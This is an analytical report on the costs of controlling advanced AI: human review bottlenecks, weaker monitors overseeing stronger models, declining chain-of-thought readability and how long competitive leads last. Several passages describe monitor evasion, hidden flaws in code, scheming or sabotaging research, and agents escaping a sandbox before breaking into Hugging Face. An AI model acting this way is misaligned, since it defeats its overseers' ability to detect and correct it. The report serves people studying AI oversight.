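Suppose a research project would take 100 days without AI. Control requires people to do five days' worth of the work themselves, mostly checks and approvals, and AI does the rest 20 times faster. The AI's part then takes 4.75 days and the people's part still takes five, so the project takes 9.75 days, compared with five for a rival that lets AI do everything.

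In general, if 5% of the original work time has to stay at human speed, the total speed-up is

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/k)

| AI speed-up without control (k) | Speed-up with human checks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 17% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 31% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 83% |

Suppose a control rule keeps 5% of a project's work at human speed while AI does the rest k times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the project can never go more than 20 times faster than it did without AI. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs that can run only partly in parallel. A developer that tried the rule at k = 2 would measure a loss of about 5% in speed and could reasonably consider that small. At k = 20, the same rule would cut the project's speed by about half.

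The table assumes that all other work stops while people check. If half the checking can overlap with other work, it adds only 2.5 days, and the loss at k = 20 falls from 49% to 31%. The table also assumes that extra reviewers don't shorten the checks, that AI speeds up everything else evenly, and that checking still takes five days even if the AI produces far more to check.

The least realistic assumption is that the rival needs no people. OpenAI's agents still needed human help with over half of their longer successful tasks in 2026. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another limit that would apply to every company. Some AI products have to fail in real use before they can improve, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. If these limits keep 3% of the work at human speed for both developers, and control adds another 5% for the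 leader, the loss at k = 100 is about 55% instead of 83%.

That is still a large loss. To keep the loss to 10% under the table's original assumptions, a leader would have to cut the five days of checks to about five hours at k = 20, and to under an hour at k = 100.

One software company has already had to decide what to do when AI produces more than people can review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

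The firm kept up mostly by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's pull requests by about 1.5, so reviewers came under strain at a speed-up far below those at which the table shows large losses.

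The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not seem to need extra bug fixes in the following two weeks. They warn that these measures miss slow damage, and that the firm may have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written. They also studied only one company, which spent unusually heavily on AI tools.

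For ordinary software, the firm's trade-off may be a good one. It is less reassuring for control, because these measures only pick up mistakes that somebody notices, and a model that sabotages code would try to avoid detection. A developer whose safety depends on human review would have to accept delays rather than clear a backlog by letting a third of all changes through without it. Even at this firm, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable ones.

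Evidence from AI research code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for who contributed the changes. But for the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate was already only about 50% before coding agents came into use, and it then fell below 30%.

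### Monitors that fall behind

Developers can use other models for some of the checking, but they need a reason to trust those models, and weaker ones are usually easier to trust. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how much a weaker model can catch. They had models of different abilities play both roles in four games in which a guard tries to oversee an adversary.

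They scored the models with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the guard's rating in a game is G and the adversary's is H, the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model received one rating as a guard and another as an adversary. A guard rated 400 points below its adversary wins about one game in eleven. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They modelled skill at each game as flat below a minimum level of general ability, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once a model had mastered the game.

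| Game | The guard's task | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping, in a text simulation | Guard | 9.4% |

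The 400-point gap in the last column is in general ability. The percentages are calculated from the fitted lines. They assume that the developer crosses the gap in the best number of steps, with each checked model overseeing a slightly stronger one, and that every step has to succeed. Debate does so much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimated success rates generally fell as the gap widened further.

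The other results are more encouraging. In three of the four games, extra ability helped the guard more than the adversary, so oversight would get easier if both improved at the same pace. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to what agents do inside AI companies, extra ability helped the adversary more. Even there, stronger adversaries won more often because more of their altered programs worked, and the flaws were no harder to spot.

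These percentages don't estimate how often control would fail at a real company. Engels and colleagues told ordinary models to play the adversary, and a model with bad intentions of its own might behave differently. The games were simple, and the flaws in the code were often obvious to people. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although one missed problem could make the next easier to miss. Arena votes partly reflect which answers people like, so they measure ability imperfectly.

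The study measured how often oversight succeeds and left out what it costs. But a widening capability gap raises overhead if the developer wants to stay equally safe. Imagine a monitor that gives every action a suspicion score. The scores of harmless actions form a bell curve around one average, and those of harmful actions form an equally wide curve around a higher one. The developer sets the alarm low enough to catch 99% of harmful actions. As the two curves move closer together, more and more harmless actions set it off. With 100,000 actions a day, two minutes of human time for each alarm and an eight-hour working day, the staff requirement would be:

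| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Harmless actions flagged | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 104 |
| 2 | 63% | 262 |

The inputs are invented, and a real developer would have a second model review most alarms before any person did. Still, the number of staff needed grows much faster than the monitor deteriorates, so a monitor that has become somewhat worse at telling harmful from harmless actions could cost far more to use at the same level of safety.

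### Reasoning that is harder to read

A weaker model can monitor a stronger one more easily if the stronger one writes down its plans. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' limited control over their reasoning text as reassuring. By September, at least one model had much more control. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast.

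OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

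OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do more than what it tends to do. It found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so it may have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more.

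Models with more control over the text aren't necessarily better at hiding things. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, they were no better at getting past monitoring.

Several causes of the decline seem likely to persist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, lists three: models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, much of which developers have to supervise in training; they are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning; and they can do more without writing anything down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over its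 written reasoning. They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

Like OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees such a trend in the tests it runs before models are released. The tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

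More efficient designs may increase control overhead. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. If a less readable design gets more out of each chip, a developer that insists on readable reasoning gives up that efficiency. The lost efficiency is part of its control overhead, but no estimate of monitoring costs would include it.

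When a model's reasoning is harder to read, developers also add other safeguards. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also introduced alignment tests that can block a model's internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff get the model as a coding agent. These measures take time as well as computing power. Pachocki expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, the main overhead for stronger models may be the wait until the developer is confident enough in its monitoring to continue.

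### Work too new to check

Readable reasoning is of limited use if nobody can tell whether the result is correct. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, imagines a model whose reasoning has grown from a short text into something like the written record of a whole society. No person could read much of it. Spot checks would help little because each passage would depend on so much context, and summarising the record accurately would be a difficult research problem.

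How much human checking slows the work depends on the task. People can check a faster version of an existing program by running both versions and comparing the answers. Checking a new theory of how to align very capable models might take experts almost as long as developing one. If half of the original work time stays at human speed, the formula gives a total speed-up of just under 2 at k = 100, a loss of 98%.

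A developer could avoid these losses by using AI only where results are easy to check, but that would favor capabilities research over safety research. Capabilities work often has a clear score, such as the share of test problems a new model solves. Safety research has fewer such scores, especially for models that nobody has built yet. A leader that used AI mainly for checkable work might keep up with its rivals but fall behind on the research meant to make its next model safe.

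### What could hold the overhead down

A company that builds stronger models can use some of them as monitors, and Engels and colleagues' results suggest that monitors often gain more from extra ability than the models they watch. Monitoring systems also improve through engineering. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its expanded system on a replay of the agents' activity before the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about this incident when it ran the test, but in September the system also caught a new breach during training within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

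This reply addresses falling accuracy well as long as the guard is strong and trustworthy. Developers are usually least certain of the strongest model's intentions, so the guard tends to be an older model. Suppose models gain 100 rating points every six months, and a developer needs six months to establish that a model can be trusted as a guard. The guard is then 100 points behind. If progress becomes four times faster and vetting still takes six months, the guard is 400 points behind, the gap at which Engels and colleagues' estimates are so low. Recursive self-improvement could therefore widen the gap between the guard and the model it monitors, even if every guard is better than the last.

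A developer could shorten the delay by having its newest model monitor other copies of itself, but the monitor might then share their weaknesses. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model missed some violations by an older one in an AISI test, and that AISI sees a risk of shared blind spots.

Cheap checks could keep computing costs low even if the best monitors become expensive. If a cheap first stage like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems can clear 95% of activity, the expensive monitor only has to read the remaining 5%.

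Human time can fall too, because AI can speed up review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of software developers, found that 79% had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. If AI helps people check ten times as fast, the five days of checks in the example take half a day, and the loss at k = 20 falls from 49% to about 5%.

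That would be a very good result for the leader, but it has to keep improving, because at k = 100 the same half-day of checks reduces speed by almost a third. The reviewers would also be relying on AI to tell them what a change does and where to look. If they can't trust that AI, they have to check its explanations too. *Level Up!* found that 89% of developers check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid, which is sensible but uses up some of the time saved.

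Cheap checks are least useful for unfamiliar work. A filter can clear routine actions because there are many past examples like them, but an unusual experiment looks suspicious even if it is harmless. The share of work that needs expensive review might therefore rise as AI agents move from routine coding to original research.

AI can also do security work. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI, and he wants models to secure infrastructure and invent new protective measures. Such work could make one-off engineering much cheaper. It also helps when people can't read a model's reasoning, because a well-built sandbox stops an agent from reaching other systems even if nobody understands its plans.

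However, sandboxing a model doesn't check whether its research is sound. It also rules out some tasks, and the sandbox has to withstand models that are getting better at breaking into computer systems. It is unclear whether AI labour would make defence cheaper overall. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls Pachocki's case circular because Pachocki would use more powerful AI to address the dangers of powerful AI. The case is stronger if models that developers can already trust are good enough to do the defensive work.

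The last reply is that monitoring can grow along with a company's computing without taking a larger share of it. If monitoring takes 20% as much computing as the work it covers, the figure OpenAI reports for its internal research, a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many agents and monitor all of them at the same 20% overhead.

The arithmetic is right, and it gives a strong reason to think that having more to monitor does not by itself make monitoring unaffordable. The share could even fall, from 20% to 10%, if each agent needs twice as much computing as its predecessor and the monitor stays the same. But the monitor would then be less capable relative to the agent it watches. Keeping the same level of safety might require a bigger monitor or several readings of each action, which would raise the share again.

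The reply doesn't work for human time, because people's working hours don't grow with the supply of chips. A company that runs ten times as many agents could hire ten times as many reviewers for routine work, but probably not ten times as many people who understand frontier research.

These replies make it plausible that the computing overhead of control will stay modest for quite a while. They are less convincing about the overhead from human judgement and from the time it takes to establish trust, both of which matter more as AI works faster.

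### How capable a model control has to cover

Many control researchers don't claim that overhead would stay small, or that control would work at all, for models of unlimited ability. Wentworth quotes a statement of their position, which is that AI companies need no fundamental breakthroughs to control early "transformatively useful" AIs, even if those AIs intentionally try to subvert the safety measures. Such AIs would be the first able to change the world substantially, for instance by greatly speeding up research. The plan is to use them under control long enough to learn how to make stronger models safe.

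Wentworth accepts that control might work for such systems but disputes how much it would achieve. He thinks the main danger comes from later AI, especially superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the path to disaster he considers most typical, a company asks an early AI to work out how to align superintelligence, and the AI, without plotting anything, produces work that looks good but is wrong. Nobody notices the error, because the only conclusive test would be to build the superintelligence. The company believes it has a solution and builds it.

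He adds that many researchers put the chance of disaster at 2% to 20% because they are thinking of an early AI that successfully schemes against its developers. He finds that range sensible for this danger but believes most of the risk lies elsewhere.

Buck Shlegeris, one of control's main proponents, replied that Wentworth had described its main limitations fairly, but he was not convinced that control should therefore receive less than, say, 20% of the effort in safety research. He thought it was clearly worth stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research, whatever comes later. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming models as part of the control problem, although researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes. He expected control to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models too, though he admitted the term is vague.

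About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagreed but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Another participant in the discussion objected that companies would use controlled AIs to speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment, so the gap between the two might stay the same or widen. A defender of control answered that the same could be said of nearly any plan that doesn't include a pause, and that control isn't meant to be a complete plan. This is a fair defence of control as a research field, but a developer that relies on control still needs to plan how it will use the AI labour it gains, including how much goes to safety.

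The dispute matters for overhead because, under the narrower claim, control only has to last until the developer has a model it can trust. The leader may then never need human checks at k = 100. It might have to accept the losses at k = 5 or 10, which are 17% and 31% in the example, but only for a limited time. If the research succeeds, the leader could then relax many of the restrictions and reduce its overhead.

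But the plan is worthwhile because of safety research, which is among the hardest work to check. Leike argued that developers could tolerate a very large overhead on such research because it uses relatively little computing. That argument is good if more computing can make the results more reliable, for example by having many models criticise each one, but it is much weaker if a few experts need three months to understand a proposed solution and the leader's rival is two months behind.

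If Wentworth is right, honest mistakes could be just as dangerous as sabotage, so the leader should expect to spend more time on this checking than control alone would require. A company that safely contained its agents at an overhead of 10% might still need a long delay before it could responsibly build the next model. If it still had no trustworthy successor after that delay, it would have to keep waiting or use a model more capable than its control measures were designed for.

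## How large leads are and how long they last

Whether a developer can keep its lead while it waits for a model it trusts depends on how soon its rivals would catch up. Researchers usually estimate that time from public test scores and release dates. Their estimates range from a few weeks to more than a year, depending on the rival, and they don't cover models that companies have not released.

### Who has held first place

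Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each benchmark. In general form, such a curve is

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's general capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how steeply results improve as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty gets 73% and a model 20 points above gets 88%. The curves put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so Epoch can still compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one after the older benchmarks have become too easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about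 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 had the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch counts models and not companies. In a later edition of the index, eight of the 17 record-setting models after GPT-4 replaced a model from the same company. Grouping that edition's record by company gives much longer stays:

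| Company in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Until September |

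Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI was first about 80% of the time.

Even the length of these stays doesn't measure how far behind the rivals were. If a company releases a slightly better model every few weeks, each one stays at the top only briefly, even if no rival comes close. Companies were releasing models quickly by late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google released four in seven weeks.

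Any higher score also counts as a change of leader in this record. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in first place by scoring 0.3 points higher, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch says that several stays in first place would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in one edition and 0.8 points behind in a later one.

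A more useful measure is how long another company took to beat a leading model's score. Google took 103 days to pass GPT-5, OpenAI took 23 to pass Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic took 47 to pass GPT-5.5 Pro. Leads over the nearest American rival have mostly lasted between a few weeks and a few months. The main exception since GPT-4 is OpenAI's o3, which no rival beat for seven months, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after 12 weeks.

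Leads had not grown longer by the autumn of 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Astra at 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. At a rate of 14 points a year, that two-point lead amounts to about seven weeks. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. If the race is about using models to build better models, software engineering probably matters more than mathematics, and Anthropic could claim to have been ahead.

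Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has its own index. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two above Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Fable 5.1 was eight points behind Astra on the same index and slightly behind a model from Meta, whereas Epoch ranked it second, behind Astra.

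The order soon changed again. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Deutscher, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, 2026). By the 17th, it ranked first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place, one point behind OpenAI. With margins this small, the choice of tests can decide which company counts as the leader.

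### Open-weight and Chinese models

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. An earlier Epoch analysis put the lag at three months.

Four months may understate the gap. Edwards and Emberson also report an average difference of 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. At a rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months.

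This gap matters for control because nobody can force people who download a model to monitor it. It suggests how soon anyone with enough chips can run a comparable model without any control, whatever the leading companies do.

The gap between American and Chinese developers is similar, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

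Epoch's calculation ended around December 2025. Applying the same rule to its later scores gives a gap of about seven months on 15 July 2026, when the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the gap fell to a little over four months. Between strong Chinese releases, the gap grows by a day each day. An estimate made just before a release can therefore be months longer than one made just after it, even though little has changed in either country's research.

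### Models that companies hold back

All these gaps are measured from public release dates. If the leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and its rival releases models after one month, the leader's real advantage is three months longer than the public one. If the rival holds its models back longer than the leader does, the public gap overstates the lead, and the supposed leader may be behind.

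OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later, on 16 April 2025. For the last 16 days before the release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place on Epoch's index. The released o3 scored more than two points higher. The version OpenAI had in December may have been weaker, but OpenAI could easily have had a better unreleased model while Google held first place.

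Anthropic was in a similar position in November 2026. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research concerned an internal model, Model 4. Anthropic had newly released Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 was a variant of Model 3. He describes Models 3 and 4 as reasonably close in capability. But METR had also tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. This difference matters because recursive self-improvement depends on the model the company's own researchers use.

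OpenAI also used its GPT-6.2 models internally before release, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Between two companies that both do this, the effects partly cancel, and outsiders can't tell which has the better unreleased model. The effects probably don't cancel between the United States and China. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush their models out, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best ones for months. The article adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, a personal estimate that would make the lead about nine months instead of seven.

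### How followers keep up

A lead also depends on how much a rival can learn from the leader. ChinaTalk compares fast-following to "drafting" in cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and can keep pace with less effort.

One way to follow the leader is distillation, in which a developer asks the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is often much cheaper than learning to produce them from scratch. ChinaTalk reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million such exchanges by Chinese companies, including roughly 13 million by MiniMax, mostly on coding by AI agents. It attributes a campaign of 151 million exchanges, disclosed in September, to Alibaba.

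Followers have other advantages that don't require contact with the leader's model. They can use techniques the leader has already shown to work and skip the ones that failed. They can buy training data and practice environments for reinforcement learning a few months later at a fraction of the original price. They can also read published research, hear about ideas from people in the industry, or steal secrets. Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which he sees as a tension in Anthropic's strategy of staying ahead to set an example.

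The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation is worth. According to ChinaTalk, its calculation has three steps:

1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing for AI as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with computing in the past, this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
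3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, or half.

Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling gives a little over three months if all four are worth the same. The evidence for the last step is much thinner. The think tank based it on the few useful results available, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model, and other researchers' estimates vary widely.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven that Epoch observed, which seems to support the estimate. But if unreleased models make the real gap nine months, only four of the 13 months need explaining. ChinaTalk still suspects that fast-following as a whole shortens the lead by more than 6.5 months, because it includes much more than distillation. If the gap is nine months and ChinaTalk is right, the American companies would be more than 15 months ahead without fast-following, and they would need some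 advantage besides computing, such as better researchers, to be that far ahead.

Another objection is that Chinese developers could be making up the difference with more efficient methods. ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing and cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason for companies with less computing power to discover better methods faster. Companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and the efficient methods that Chinese developers find spread to American developers.

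### Withholding a release

If followers depend on the leader's released models, withholding a model also slows them down. Suppose an American company normally releases each model as soon as it is finished, and a Chinese rival catches up seven months later. The company then starts holding back every model for six months while continuing its research at full speed.

If the rival gains nothing from the releases, it still reaches each level seven months after the American company, so the technical lead stays at seven months while the public lead falls to one. If the releases save the rival six months, it eventually falls to 13 months behind the company's internal models and stays seven months behind the released ones. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the real gap between the two countries and might widen it.

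This helps a developer that wants more time to test a model before customers get it. It helps less with controlling the model inside the company, because the argument assumes that researchers there keep using it. For example, Anthropic can't count on this effect to make up for its 14-day wait, because the wait restricts its own research.

Withholding a model also works less well if companies have already made distillation difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that this has reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these defences hold, delaying a release deprives followers of much less.

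Developers' defenses against copying may not hold. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. A company that sells a coding agent can't easily hide what the agent does, because many of its actions take place on the customer's computer. A follower can copy those actions, run tests to see which programs work, and train on the successful ones. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most in coding and have come closest to American developers there.

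Release delays don't stop the other kinds of fast-following. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Followers can also keep learning from models already public, so a delay might take months to slow them. Meanwhile, the leader loses sales that would have paid for chips. ChinaTalk argues that this revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies, but it could well go to another American one.

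The most serious weakness in the argument is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all afford to train leading models without copying one another, so if one of them withholds its models for six months, it has no reason to expect the other two to slow down.

### A different lead over each rival

Epoch's rule for comparing countries also works for individual companies. Applied to its scores on 31 July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was first, it gives these gaps:

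| Developer | Best released model | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 5 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 months |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 16 months |

On that day Anthropic had no measurable lead over one rival and a lead of more than a year over another. Moonshot, a Chinese company, was closer to the front than the American companies Google, Meta and xAI, so nationality was a poor predictor of rank.

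The table was also a poor forecast, since Google was first on Artificial Analysis' index three months later. The two indexes measure different things, but Google may also have had much better models in preparation than it had released. It has the chips to close a gap quickly, which Chinese companies mostly lack. A six-month lead is therefore less secure over a company with comparable computing power than over one with a sixteenth as much.

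The lead that matters depends on what a developer fears. If it fears losing its technical lead to another American company, it has weeks, or at best a few months, and stopping its research for half a year would almost certainly use that up. If it fears that a Chinese company will overtake everyone and gain a decisive edge, it has perhaps seven to nine months, possibly more if it can prevent copying. The leading American companies share this longer lead, so if Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI and Google would probably still be ahead of China, but Anthropic might no longer be ahead of OpenAI and Google.

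## How overhead turns into lost months

A developer can weigh control overhead against its lead only if both are measured in months. The conversion depends on whether the overhead takes a steady share of computing, slows research or makes the developer wait. The conversions here are this report's own rough arithmetic on published figures, and nobody has checked them against a real race. They assume at first that capability grows steadily and that the rival, which is harder to stay ahead of than real ones, spends nothing on control, has no accidents and learns nothing from the leader.

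### Computing

If 16 times as much computing is worth about 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, each doubling is worth 3.25. A developer that needs s times as much computing as before for the same work then loses

3.25 × log₂(s) months

If monitoring adds 20% to all of a company's computing, s is 1.2 and the loss is about 0.9 months. If the company diverts 10% of its chips to control, it has to do everything else with the other 90%, so s is 1/0.9 and the loss is about half a month. Losing half the chips sets the company back 3.25 months.

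As long as its total computing keeps growing, the company reaches each level of capability about four weeks late, and the delay is the same in the third year as in the first. A three-month lead would shrink to just over two months and stay there. The loss is small, ChinaTalk explains, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing that the last one took, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

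The growth of training runs gives a rough check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 study led by Tom Cunningham of METR, cites an Epoch AI finding that training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, a doubling takes 5.2 months instead of 3.25, and the 20% overhead sets the developer back 1.4 months.

Better algorithms probably explain most of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each year a company needs only a third as much computing to reach a given capability. Combined with fivefold growth in computing, this makes effective computing grow 15-fold a year, doubling every 3.1 months. That figure is about right if a company with fewer chips keeps finding better algorithms as fast as before. If its search for algorithms slows in step with its computing, 5.2 months is closer. Companies use most of their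 computing for experiments, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes, so the true figure is probably in between.

| Computing lost to control | At 3.25 months per doubling | At 5.2 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8% diverted | 0.4 months | 0.6 months |
| 10% diverted | 0.5 months | 0.8 months |
| 20% surcharge on everything | 0.9 months | 1.4 months |
| Half diverted | 3.3 months | 5.2 months |
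| Three-quarters diverted | 6.5 months | 10.3 months |

OpenAI's monitoring would take 8% of the company's computing if the work it covers used 40%. That would delay the company by two or three weeks, which is small next to a seven-month lead over China. A 20% overhead on all computing would matter more between American companies, because it would use up more than half of a seven-week lead.

### A slower pace

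If control slows the leader's research, the loss grows every month. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and control takes away a fraction d of its pace. In each month, the rival makes a full month's progress and the leader makes 1 − d months' progress, so the lead shrinks by d months. It lasts

L / d months

| Pace lost (d) | A three-month lead lasts | A seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 months | 140 months |
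| 10% | 30 months | 70 months |
| 20% | 15 months | 35 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 14 months |

If a developer with a three-month lead slows down by 10%, its rival will catch up in two and a half years. That could be long enough for the leader to get the models it needs for safety research. If it slows down by 50%, which human checks could cause once AI speeds up research twentyfold, the rival will catch up in only six months.

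The formula is too pessimistic when rivals depend on the leader. Epoch's seven-month figure for China measures how long ago the leader had the capabilities of today's best Chinese model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, considers how long one country would take to develop the other's capabilities. The two times are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

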